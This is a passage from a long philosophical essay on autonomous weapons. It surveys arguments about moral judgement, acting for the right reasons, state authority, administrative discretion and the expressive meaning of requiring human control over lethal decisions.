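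Their comparison leaves out the soldiers who face the machines. A machine that never held fire could kill more of them than human opponents would, putting them in the position of the unlucky million. But if both armies replaced most of their soldiers with machines, the risk could fall for nearly everyone. People agreeing on rules before they knew which side they would fight on would then have a strong reason to allow machines.

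Skerker and colleagues could answer that this reason is irrelevant because nobody can give permission to something that cannot hold it. But soldiers would not have to give the machine permission. They could permit enemy officers to use machines, just as they permit them to use missiles. The accountant's client can likewise agree to let another firm see her papers. The accountant is limited by what the client actually agreed to, even though she could have agreed to more.

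Soldiers might still refuse. Simpson and Müller allow that many people might prefer a higher risk of death at human hands to a lower risk from a robot, much as some shoppers would rather pay more than have part of the price go to tax. They expect this aversion to fade as robots become familiar. If it did, soldiers could come to accept the machines, and the objection from their agreement would be contingent after all. Not everyone shares the aversion, and one of the three people who set out to explain it in the 2020 paper admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

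## Killing for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins wrote *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) with the philosopher Bradley Strawser before they worked with Skerker on the agreement between combatants. The earlier paper gives a different explanation of what is wrong with killing by machine. The three think that most objections to autonomous weapons are either contingent or so broad that they would also apply to driverless cars, which many people welcome.

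They offer two objections meant to avoid both faults. The first is that a machine can't exercise moral judgement, because nobody can reduce morality to rules. The second is that a machine doesn't act for a reason, even when it picks the right target.

### Can anyone write morality down?

John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the objection about rules in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules.
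2. Nobody can do this.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The first step relies on the idea that computers follow instructions that somebody has written. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on other philosophers to support the second. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles, including many utilitarians and Kantians, usually accept that applying them takes judgement.

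One rule requires soldiers to spare anyone who surrenders. A man with raised hands is usually surrendering, but he may be signalling to a gunner behind him. An engineer could add a rule for telling the two apart, but somebody would have to interpret that rule as well. At some point a person just has to see that a rule applies. The three doubt that a programmed machine could have this ability, though they don't commit to an account of what it is. It might be practical wisdom, for instance, or require consciousness.

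The objection's defenders argue that its premises, if true, are true of every future machine. A critic might reply that the objection is still contingent, since either premise could be false, but the chance of being wrong about a claim doesn't make the claim temporary. Danaher still isn't certain of the second premise, and he remarks that people who say what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be proved wrong.

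The objection also gives little indication of how often a machine would err. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads what he sees. A machine with no moral judgement picks the wrong one 5% of the time. The machine's error rate already includes any wrongful deaths that its lack of judgement causes. If judgement matters only because it prevents wrongful deaths, the objection gives no reason to prefer the soldier.

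### Machines that learn from examples

Danaher also objects that engineers no longer have to write the rules, because they can give a machine many sample cases and let it work out its own principles. Large language models take this approach much further. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels, court judgments and arguments about right and wrong, and then adjust it using ratings of its answers. The result is billions of numbers, none of which is a moral principle. Some developers also give their models written principles, but the model has to interpret them.

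A defender of the objection could reply that the model still follows rules, because every step it takes is arithmetic. The first premise is true in that sense of "rules", but McDowell and Dancy's arguments no longer support the second. They argued that nobody can state principles that settle every moral case. They didn't show that no arithmetical process could reach sound verdicts, and their arguments are compatible with the possibility that the human brain carries out such a process.

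Whether these models judge well is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice rather than whether it was right.

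*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how several models and people responded to moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A weapon with this bias might answer "no" when a commander asked whether to attack a truck, and "no" again when she asked whether to let it pass. The paper traces the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which suggests that different training could reduce them.

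Both papers tested models that are now old, and neither tested decisions about targets. The bias shows that a model can explain itself well and still judge inconsistently. It doesn't prove that the models lack judgement altogether, because people's moral judgements also shift with wording.

Schwarz and Renic, replying to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), argue that machines can't draw on experiences of their own, aren't sensitive to vulnerability and have no conception of the value of life. More training might not supply these. A model may have learned from thousands of accounts of bereavement, but it has never lost anyone. It's not clear that this must make its verdicts worse, since a judge can sentence fairly for a crime she has never suffered, but it bears more directly on the machine's reasons for reaching them.

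### What it takes to act for a reason

The argument about reasons applies even to a machine that always decides correctly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that anyone who makes a life-and-death decision in war must make it for the right reasons. They argue that a machine can't do this because it doesn't act for reasons at all, and that it is therefore wrong to let one decide.

Philosophers have two main accounts of acting for a reason. In Donald Davidson's account, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together lead them to act. For example, a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. In the other account, which Korsgaard and others have defended, she must treat something as a reason, as when she takes the stuffiness of the room to count in favour of opening the window.

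When an automatic vent opens in a stuffy room, the stuffiness explains why it opens, but the vent doesn't want fresh air or treat the stuffiness as a reason to open. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is like the vent. When it fires at a man because he is carrying a rocket launcher, the launcher explains the shot but isn't the weapon's reason for killing him. Skerker and colleagues add that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness.

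Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, objects that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though not human ones, and that people will find those reasons hard to determine. If he only means that something explains each decision, then something also explains what the vent does. But some philosophers think a belief or a desire is simply a state that guides behaviour in the right way. On that view, a sophisticated military agent might have both, and the argument would have to show that the agent's reasons were the wrong kind.

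### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Two hypothetical cases support the claim that reasons matter in war. In the first, a racist fights in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, because he hates the enemy. He kills scores of enemy soldiers but always obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. The second case, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in full in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, involves a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never counts harm to others as a reason against an act. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too kills many enemies within the rules.

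Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expect most people to be uneasy about sending either man to war. A good soldier could have killed the same people lawfully, so they infer that the unease is about the men's reasons. The racist acts for bad reasons, whereas the sociopath is incapable of acting for moral ones. His case therefore allows the argument to move from bad motives to a machine with no motives at all. (Madock describes the sociopath as killing indiscriminately, which would spoil the example, because he would then be breaking the rules.)

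The three accept that armies can't keep every sociopath out, but they distinguish between expecting a few to get in and deliberately recruiting large numbers of them. For a state, buying a fleet of autonomous weapons would be more like the second.

Another explanation for the unease is that nobody would trust these men. A soldier who hates the enemy may break the rules when his officers aren't watching, and readers may still suspect this even though the example rules it out. Suppose instead that a soldier retires after thirty years without a single violation, and his diary later shows that he never cared whether his enemies lived or died. Many people would think less of him, but fewer would conclude that all his killings had been impermissible.

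Dombrovszki replies that the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature", because armies want machines without a moral sense that will follow directions precisely. This explains why an army might want such weapons, but it might want obedient sociopaths for the same reason.

### Right intention

Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, has long required right intention as well as a just cause. A state that has been invaded has a just cause, but if it fights back only to seize its neighbour's oil, it lacks right intention.

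The requirement is usually stated as applying to whoever decides to go to war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend it to soldiers, citing a letter in which Augustine told the Roman general Boniface to fight only out of necessity and for the sake of peace. Thomas Aquinas, who quoted Augustine with approval, was also concerned with the dispositions that people bring to war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser find the same concern in Nagel.

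It's less clear that these writers would object to a machine that kills. In his discussion of right intention, Aquinas quotes Augustine's list of what is wrong in war, which includes the desire to do harm, cruel vengeance and the lust for power. A machine has none of these. The list condemns bad motives, so it would take a separate argument to show that having no motive is also a fault. Augustine and Aquinas also worried about what killing does to the person who kills, which is no reason to keep a person in that role.

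Dombrovszki denies that traditional just war theory requires each soldier to have the right intention. The law of war doesn't require it either, so a soldier who shoots a lawful target in a lawful way commits no crime even if he hates the person he shoots.

### Why driverless cars are meant to escape

A driverless car may also have to make lethal decisions. If its brakes fail, it may have to hit one of two pedestrians, and, like an autonomous weapon, it does not act for reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser give two grounds for treating cars differently. People build cars for the peaceful purpose of making travel safer, and cars make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas weapons would make them all the time.

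Dombrovszki replies that only accidental civilian deaths should count in this comparison, because soldiers are legitimate targets. By that measure, the difference between cars and weapons is slight, and the three don't say how many lethal decisions would be too many. He adds that in a just war, the weapons are also meant to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner.

His way of counting assumes what is in dispute, because the argument is meant to cover the killing of enemy soldiers too. But he is right that frequency is a weak ground for distinguishing weapons from cars. If a machine must not decide who dies without acting for a reason, a car that does so even once breaks the same rule. The difference in purpose is more promising if it concerns what the machine is for rather than the good its owner hopes to do, since a weapon selects people in order to kill them, while a car that hits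 a pedestrian was designed to avoid people.

The three don't insist on the distinction. If it fails, they are willing to say that any machine should have to meet a high standard before it makes life-and-death decisions, and that perhaps no machine could meet it.

### No right reasons, but no wrong ones

A machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones. Purves and Jenkins accept this in a later paper with Skerker, where they write that the objection "cuts both ways" and that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would count in favour of machines.

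Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022). He argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reason are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. Judging by reasons alone, he would prefer troops only if they were ideal. He adds that even this preference could be challenged on the grounds that machines preserve human life.

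Defense One (2015) argues that a human soldier, unlike a machine, might at least act for the right reasons. It acknowledges that some soldiers are openly racist and kill out of hate or anger, and that few think about the moral worth of the person they are shooting at.

The value of that possibility depends on how often soldiers kill for the right reasons and how bad the alternatives are. Suppose that a killing for the right reasons involves no wrong, a killing for no moral reason counts as 1 unit of wrong, and a killing out of hatred counts as 3. If machines, which act for no moral reason, kill 100 lawful targets, the total is 100 units. If soldiers kill another 100, 50 for the right reasons, 30 for no moral reason and 20 out of hatred, the total is 90, so the soldiers do slightly better despite being far from ideal. If they instead killed 40 for the right reasons, 30 for no moral reason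 and 30 out of hatred, the total would be 120, and the machines would do better.

So Young's conclusion requires hatred to be common among soldiers, or much worse than indifference. It isn't enough that soldiers are imperfect. The survey of US troops in Iraq that Arkin relied on can't settle this, because it included no question about why troops killed.

Skerker and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only the capacity to act for the right reasons, so their argument doesn't depend on soldiers' actual motives. It still relies on the agreement between combatants.

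### The commander's reasons

It may be a mistake to look for reasons in the machine, just as it would be a mistake to ask for a bullet's reasons for killing someone. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard objects that the argument needs a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them, which he finds incoherent.

Dombrovszki's version doesn't depend on what kind of thing the weapon is. He argues that, because of the chain of command, armies hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He discusses an example that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser borrow from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts out of spite.

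If the giver sends the flowers by courier, the gift is just as generous when the courier is bored or dislikes Mary. This supports Dombrovszki, but here the giver has already chosen the recipient. If the giver had instead told the courier to hand the flowers to anyone who looked as though they needed cheering up, any generous thought about a particular person would have to be the courier's. A machine sent against a unit that the commander has seen firing is like the first courier, while one sent to search a province for a month is like the second.

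Dombrovszki's reply also has a drawback. If the commander's intention is enough, then sending the sociopath isn't wrong either, as long as his officers mean well. Anyone who still objects to sending him must think that the motives of the person who fires matter too.

### Does the motive affect whether an act is permissible?

Some philosophers deny that a person's intention determines whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot with orders to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may drop the bombs. Thomson thought it would be absurd to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. On this view, the answer should depend on what the bombs will do and what the attack will achieve.

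T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explained why people are tempted to think otherwise. They use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. People can condemn the racist soldier for deciding badly, but it doesn't follow that he should have held his fire. Scanlon allowed that intentions can matter indirectly, for instance because they help to predict what a person will do next. That fits the suspicion that the racist soldier will sooner or later kill someone he shouldn't.

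The strongest evidence on the other side comes from discrimination. An employer may turn down an applicant for many reasons, but turning her down because of her race seems wrong, and not merely a sign of bad character. Scanlon replies that such a decision has a meaning for the applicant, and for others like her, that an ordinary rejection lacks. A killing out of racial hatred might have a similar meaning. But if such acts are wrong because they are insulting, a killing by a machine without motives is not wrong for that reason unless, as Sparrow argues, sending the machine is also an insult.

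If Thomson and Scanlon are right, killing can be permissible even when it isn't done for the right reasons, so the argument against machines fails. James Simpson (2024) also rejects the argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*. He considers its strongest form, in which machines make moral decisions as good as people's, and concludes that there is very good reason to think it unsound, meaning that it has a false premise or its conclusion doesn't follow.

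Purves, Jenkins and Strawser require the right reasons only for decisions about life and death. Madock tries to refute their argument with an example in which two countries settle a war by sending only machines into an area with no civilians, and both accept the result. He reasons that the war must be permissible because nobody dies, yet the machines still don't act for the right reasons. He concludes that the argument forbids something plainly permissible and must be wrong. But a machine that shoots another machine isn't making a decision about life and death, so the argument doesn't forbid this war.

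### The same man, killed with hatred or without a motive

Suppose a soldier who hates the enemy shoots a lawful target, and in a second case a machine with no motive shoots that target. Everything else is the same, including the shot, the military gain and the risk to civilians. The table shows how the main views judge the two killings.

| View | Soldier who kills out of hatred | Machine with no motive | Reason for human control? |
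|---|---|---|---|
| Motives don't affect permissibility | Permissible, though he deserves criticism | Permissible | No |
| Whoever decides must have the right reasons | Wrong | Wrong | Only if soldiers often have the right reasons |
| Whoever decides must not have wrong reasons | Wrong | Not wrong | No, it favours the machine |
| The commander's reasons are the ones that count | Depends on the commander | Depends on the commander | Not for each shot |
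| Whoever decides must be capable of moral reasons | Permissible, if he is capable of them | Wrong | Yes |

Only the last view always prefers the soldier, even when he enjoys the killing. It is hard to see how this respects the man he shoots. A defender could reply that the soldier might have decided not to shoot. That is true, but it makes the chance of mercy the reason for human control, and a soldier full of hatred is unlikely to show mercy.

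Under the requirement to have the right reasons, the soldier also acts wrongly, which is a more natural verdict. But the requirement supports human control only to the extent that armies can identify soldiers who kill with regret and for a just cause. If the machine were more accurate, a commander who insisted on soldiers would also accept more wrongful civilian deaths. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't ask her to insist on soldiers in every case, since they accept that a machine that made fewer mistakes could be the better choice overall.

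## State authority to kill and the need for a human author

A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, but a private citizen may not, however good her motives and however well she understands what a life is worth. The soldier has this permission because he acts for a state, and some opponents of autonomous weapons base their objection on that fact. They hold that a killing by a state is legitimate only if a person with public authority decides on it and can answer for it, a condition that even a machine with perfect aim would not meet.

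### From the state's permission to an official who judges

The argument starts from the premise that a state may kill only for the sake of the people it serves, so it holds the power to kill on their behalf. A general who sends his troops to kill a business rival commits murder, even if the same troops lawfully killed enemy soldiers that morning.

A state can't pull a trigger, so it acts through offices, such as those of judge, minister and platoon commander, each with limited powers. Suppose a court sentences a burglar to five years in prison, and his neighbour locks him in a cellar for exactly five years. The burglar loses as much liberty as the court intended, but the neighbour has kidnapped him because he had no authority to carry out the sentence.

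Holding an office also requires using judgment. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they leave some decisions to officials and expect them to consider the facts. If a minister with the power to pardon prisoners draws lots to choose whom to release, the minister hasn't considered whether anyone deserved a pardon. Similarly, supporters of the argument conclude that if an autonomous weapon selects the people who die, nobody has exercised the state's power to kill them, so the killings lack authority even when the targets are lawful.

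The claim about judgement is the most controversial of these, because an official also judges when she decides to use the machine.

### Authorship and blame

The question of who authored a killing, meaning whose act it was, is separate from the question of who deserves punishment or criticism if it was wrong. People often confuse authorship with blame, partly because both seem to be absent when a machine selects the target. A Geneva Academy briefing quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's remark that, in a purely automatic killing, the only person who directly caused the death would seem to be the victim.

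Sparrow's 2007 argument, that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's war crime, applies only to the 1 strike in 100 in which the more accurate machine wrongly kills a civilian. The demand for a human author also applies to the other 99, even though there is nothing to punish anyone for in those strikes.

The philosopher Patrick Lin suggests in Defense One that a state could solve the problem of accountability by naming a responsible party in advance, though this might be unfair to that party. But this wouldn't give the killings a human author, because an officer who agrees to be punished for whatever a machine later does hasn't decided on any of the deaths.

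| Case | Did an official decide on the killing? | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier lawfully shoots an enemy, as ordered | Yes | No, because nobody did wrong |
| A machine kills a lawful target weeks after launch | Doubtful | No, for the same reason |
| The machine kills a civilian, and an officer had agreed to answer for its errors | Doubtful | Yes, by agreement |

Criminal liability for a killing and authorship of it are connected in law. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, summarises a talk in which the lawyer Neha Jain said that criminal law requires control at the time of the act. Someone who could no longer affect a killing when it happened is therefore hard to convict, and it is also doubtful that this person authored the killing.

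### Delegating the power to kill

Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives the best-known version of the argument about weapons in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He argues that armies delegate authority from the commander-in-chief down to the private, always to a person who is responsible for using it, and that whoever delegates it must oversee that person. A machine can't be responsible, so nobody can delegate authority to it. Asaro concludes that a human being must make an informed and considered decision in each use of lethal force. He would apply the same principle to police, border guards and prisons.

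He also argues that applying the law of war requires interpretation. Under ICRC guidance, a civilian loses protection for taking part in the fighting only if the act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A villager who fires at soldiers to stop them from unlawfully killing his family doesn't meet the last condition, though he may look just like a fighter.

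A better machine might learn to recognise such cases, but Asaro says that no level of performance would be enough. He asks how anyone could ensure, without human judgement, that the killing is not arbitrary. A killing can be arbitrary because there is no good reason to choose the victim, as when guards shoot every tenth prisoner. Most killings by the more accurate machine are not arbitrary in this sense, since it has picked out enemy fighters. A killing might also be arbitrary because nobody with authority considered it, whatever reasons there were for it. All the machine's killings may be arbitrary in this second sense, but calling them so only restates Asaro's conclusion.

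He needs a separate reason to think that a human must consider each case, and he bases it on due process in the courts. He understands due process as a right to question a rule and its application to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. On his view, human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice, so a computer could not replace a judge even if it made fewer mistakes. The comparison with courts has the same weakness as the one with mandatory death sentences, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from a human gunner either.

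### Who can act for the state

Political philosophers have similarly asked whether a private company's employees can exercise the state's power if the state hires them to do so. The arguments that follow are about private companies, so applying them to autonomous weapons means extending them.

In *The Case Against Privatization*, which discusses private prisons and mercenaries, the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel argue that private people cannot carry out some of the state's decisions at all. Even if a mercenary does exactly what the state ordered, he doesn't count as carrying out the order, and his act can't be attributed to the state. The use of force then fails to achieve the end that justified it, which in war is to fight for the public good of the political community. In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) add that privatisation cuts citizens off from decisions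 and weakens their sense of shared responsibility.

A mercenary is human, so the argument that he cannot act for the state supports control by officials rather than by human beings as such. A weapon that a private contractor guided by hand throughout its flight would be under human control but still lack a public author. The argument would seem to extend to machines, which also hold no office, but only if they are more than tools, since nobody thinks that a soldier's shots become private acts because his rifle holds no office.

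Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher who wrote *The Privatized State* (2020), starts from Kant's idea that a person is unfree while subject to someone else's private will, even a kind one. Public authority solves this problem by having officials decide in everyone's name. She argues that governments bring the problem back when they hand discretion to private agents. Her chapter *The Wrong of Privatization* (2021) includes military defence among the functions that governments contract out.

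A machine has no private will to impose, but the company that built it may. Suppose a contractor trains the software that recognises fighters. Its engineers decide which mistakes to tolerate and what counts as suspicious, so people outside government help decide who is killed. If the company keeps these choices secret, the officer who launches the weapon can't explain how they affect who is killed. This is a serious problem of public authority, but the state could solve it by setting and testing the standards itself, without requiring a person to make each decision to fire.

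Some legal scholars doubt that such arguments can succeed. Volokh (2024), reviewing the books by Cordelli and by Dorfman and Harel, calls them the most sophisticated attempts so far, but observes that many critiques of privatisation presented as fundamental are either not fundamental or not about privatisation. In an earlier article, he argued that a case for treating the public and private sectors differently has to rest on how each behaves in practice. A defender of autonomous weapons could likewise argue that a case for treating soldiers and machines differently has to rest on how each behaves in practice.

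In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, a later work on AI in public institutions, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that decisions by AI algorithms often don't count as decisions made in the public's name. To count, a decision must be transparent, and people must be able to take part in it and challenge it. They think AI fails these conditions for structural reasons, not temporary ones.

A soldier's decision to fire also fails to meet the conditions for a public act. He doesn't announce it beforehand, citizens take no part in it, and the man he shoots cannot challenge it. So either no killing in war is a public act, or the conditions apply instead to the vote for war, the rules on when troops may fire and the inquiries afterwards. The second is more plausible, but it helps opponents of requiring human control, because a legislature could also debate the rules for an autonomous weapon, publish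 them and order inquiries into its strikes.

Seth Lazar clarifies what an author must be able to do. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), which concerns computational power in general, he argues that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those who hold power use it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that some ways of explaining algorithms leave citizens dependent on the people who explain them.

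For a strike, the duty means that an officer should be able to explain why the army hit a particular house on a particular night. If she can say only that the software gave the house a score of 0.93, she has reported what happened but not explained why. Soldiers may explain themselves badly, or lie, but an inquiry can cross-examine them about what they thought they were doing.

### Law without favour

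In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) starts from the same respect for public authority but reaches the opposite conclusion. The rule of law is meant to let people live under principles that officials apply impartially. Human officials inevitably fall short because they are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Engineers could build machines without these faults, so MacIntosh thinks that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible.

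He admits that the engineers are fallible too, but argues that they can write the rules without time pressure while colleagues, legislators and interest groups check the work. He imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons to take revenge for past religious conflicts. Such a government might do better to send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself.

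He answers the argument about delegation by pointing out how little many officials decide. Someone who works through a checklist to determine whether a refugee may enter the country is a "very slow" cog in a machine that policymakers designed. Police officers enforce laws that they have no authority to change. He thinks sending a robot into battle is ethically much like sending a soldier, since in both cases a commander relies on a deputy she doesn't directly control.

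MacIntosh also discusses a case from Michael Horowitz in which a machine is the general and a human soldier carries out its instructions to kill. He thinks it matters more whether morality was in control than whether humans were sufficiently in control. The case is awkward for anyone who wants a human author. A person decides to fire, but the attack still lacks a human author because no person has decided that it is worth making.

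MacIntosh's argument is strongest where the rules are clear but officials bend them. It is weaker where the rules themselves are unfair, because a machine ordered to treat every man from one ethnic group as a fighter would apply that order impartially.

MacIntosh's own example of an automated judge shows a further problem. The machine picks at random among the interpretations that the parties propose, searches past cases for statements that support its pick, and presents these as its reasons. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh thinks people could live with the results, since many cases have several defensible answers and "good enough is all that law ever is". But two defendants in identical positions could receive opposite verdicts by chance, which undermines equal treatment. The stated reasons would also not be the real reasons the defendant lost, so nobody could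 give Lazar's kind of explanation. MacIntosh could fairly reply that a human judge also finds one reading attractive and then looks for cases to support it. But she may change her mind when the other side's argument turns out to be better, while his machine stops at the first answer it can defend.

MacIntosh accepts limits to automation. Some law consists of unambiguous rules, such as those on parking, but much of it may be a continuing argument about what the rules ought to mean, and a full participant has to know when to break them. He would let a machine choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons in its setting. He also says that a machine without feelings might be fit to rule people but not to vote with them, because it has no interests of its own. So even he distinguishes working out good rules from being a citizen in whose name a government acts.

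### What a decision at the moment of killing adds

A legislature that votes for war and a commander who launches a weapon both make decisions with public authority. Lin suggests that if moral reflection is required, the weapon's designers and the political leaders who authorise it could do the reflecting. Governments already work this way in less serious matters. MacIntosh notes that a computer checks most people's tax returns without any official reading them, yet the resulting demand for money still comes from the state.

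Unlike a taxpayer, someone killed by mistake cannot ask a person to reconsider. But this is equally true of someone killed by a cruise missile, so it doesn't explain why a human decision to launch is enough for a cruise missile but not for an autonomous weapon.

Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, offers a better explanation. In *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) treat much of modern warfare as the work of an executive authority that must exercise discretion before it acts. In a 2016 talk to experts at the UN, Lieblich argued that officials must not bind their discretion in advance, because they would then be unable to consider each case and adjust. An army binds its discretion in this way when it uses a weapon that follows its program, because any judgement the programmers exercised came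 too early to take account of the particular case.

He reads the treaty duty of "constant care" as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing, while Heller reads it as a duty to use whatever kills fewer civilians. The phrase alone hardly settles which reading is right.

One of the cases Lieblich cites is less strict than his conclusion. A British ministry refused to give grants for items costing less than £25 each, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the refusal, ruling that an authority may adopt a firm policy as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a commander could fix a weapon's rules in advance if someone watched for exceptions and could recall the weapon. Nobody would have to approve each shot, but because an enemy soldier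 can't present objections, the person watching would have to look for reasons to make an exception.

Lieblich argues that a commander faces a dilemma. If she can't predict what the weapon will do, its decisions aren't hers, and if she can, the weapon must be too simple to comply with the law. This overlooks partial predictability. An officer knows what her experienced soldiers are likely to do in a village without being able to predict every shot, and she might come to know a machine in a similar way.

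His treatment of older weapons is more convincing. Nobody can recall a bullet or a shell either, but circumstances rarely change in the short time before it lands. An autonomous weapon may operate long enough that the commander's reasons for using it no longer apply. A landmine can also outlast those reasons, but he thinks commanders are careful with landmines because they are obviously unintelligent, whereas commanders are tempted to let a sophisticated weapon's apparent judgement replace their own. A later decision therefore adds up-to-date knowledge, which matters more the longer the weapon operates.

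A later decision can also turn the permission to kill that Shany and Shereshevsky stress into a choice to kill. A legislature that votes for war permits its soldiers to kill enemy soldiers without deciding that any particular one should die. Someone still has to decide that, but a commander can do so for a whole group at once by ordering her troops to attack everyone in a trench.

Once a commander has given an order, it is unclear how much discretion her soldiers have left. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, objects that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is for. An order relieves the soldier of weighing the case again, and he must disobey only if it is manifestly unlawful. If soldiers differed from machines only by exercising administrative discretion, the difference would disappear once military lawyers had approved every order. Bassok thinks that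 it would remain, because a soldier may recoil from an order that the lawyers have cleared, and on this view he is more a check on the author of the decision to kill than its author.

Lieblich's objection also depends on the state of technology. He applies it to machines that run on predetermined algorithms and can't reflect on their own thinking, and he says it holds only as long as they lack true discretion. One of his two reasons for requiring discretion is instrumental, since he expects officials who keep adjusting to make better decisions in the long run. The other is respect for the individual, which leads back to the arguments about dignity.

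### Authority over people abroad

A state holds its power to kill on behalf of its own citizens, but in war it mostly kills foreigners. Citizens have an obvious complaint if a machine kills in their name without an official's decision. It's less clear why the victims should care whether an official decided. For example, a farmer whose daughter dies in a mistaken strike gains nothing from learning that the enemy's public was the author of her death.

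Older laws of war, such as the code the US government issued to its armies in 1863, treated an enemy's citizens as part of the enemy, and attackers owed them nothing like due process. Lieblich argues that most wars today set a powerful army against an armed group in a place with no effective government. The army has the kind of power over civilians that a government would have, so it takes on some of a government's duties to them. He points to a European data protection rule of 1995 that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. If states restrict such decisions about their own citizens, he doubts that they may impose them on others.

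This argument works best for a strong army that dominates a territory from the air, and less well for a war between two regular armies. Lieblich tries to extend it to enemy soldiers by arguing that the moral reason for attacking them is the threat they pose, so someone must judge whether a particular soldier is still a threat. But if an army owes civilians what a government owes them, it also owes them protection from avoidable mistakes. Suppose a railway ministry kept human signallers, knowing that automatic signals would prevent two of every three fatal crashes. It could not defend that choice by saying that an official had set every signal.

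Signals don't select people to kill, and a state may owe people more when it kills on purpose than when it fails to prevent an accident. Still, the extra 2 civilians who die in every 100 strikes by soldiers are also victims of the state's errors. Asaro would avoid the choice by using the machine as an adviser. If an officer fired only on targets that the machine had also approved, her veto could not add to the wrongful deaths, and each strike would have a human author. Asaro also insists that she be trained, well informed and able to deliberate, since someone who merely confirms a list of targets may be "no better than an automaton". An army can therefore use his solution only if it is willing to fight no faster than a person can deliberate.

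## What a legal requirement of human control expresses

A law can insult people without harming them in any other way. Suppose a parliament bars members of a religious minority from a ceremonial office that none of them wants. The minority still has a complaint, because the law treats them as unfit to represent the country. Sparrow thinks that an army similarly insults the people it attacks when it sends autonomous weapons to kill them, and that this insult justifies banning the weapons, however accurate they are.

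### Attitudes that nobody has to feel

In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue that states, like individuals, are responsible for what their actions express. Expressive theorists judge an action by how well it expresses the attitudes people ought to have towards one another, such as respect.

An action can express an attitude that nobody involved has. A musician can play a sad piece without feeling sad. Anderson and Pildes write that a law denying black people the vote would express contempt even if the lawmakers felt none and passed it only to please white voters. An action can also express something without anyone intending to send a message. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, even though she doesn't want anyone to notice it. So a general accused of disrespect can't clear himself just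 by saying that he feels none and meant no insult.

What an act expresses also depends on the reason for it. In an example from Anderson and Pildes, someone might not visit their mother in hospital because they want to avoid infecting her, or because they want to spare themselves unpleasantness. Avoiding unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason not to watch television, but a callous reason not to visit one's mother. Their test is whether someone with the right attitudes towards people would accept that reason for that act.

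A law that lets machines choose targets can pass this test. A state that respected enemy soldiers might well let a machine decide which of them to kill if this spared civilians, though it would hardly do so to save on salaries and training. Anyone who opposes the machines whatever the reason for using them must therefore show that their use has a public meaning that good reasons can't remove.

### Killing people like vermin

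Sparrow's account of what sending a robot to kill expresses is meant for cases in which the machine is only a tool and the commander is the killer. Even if she has some relationship with the people she kills, Sparrow thinks it is one of disrespect. Whether treatment is respectful depends partly on convention, by which he means shared understandings, not formal rules. He believes most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin.

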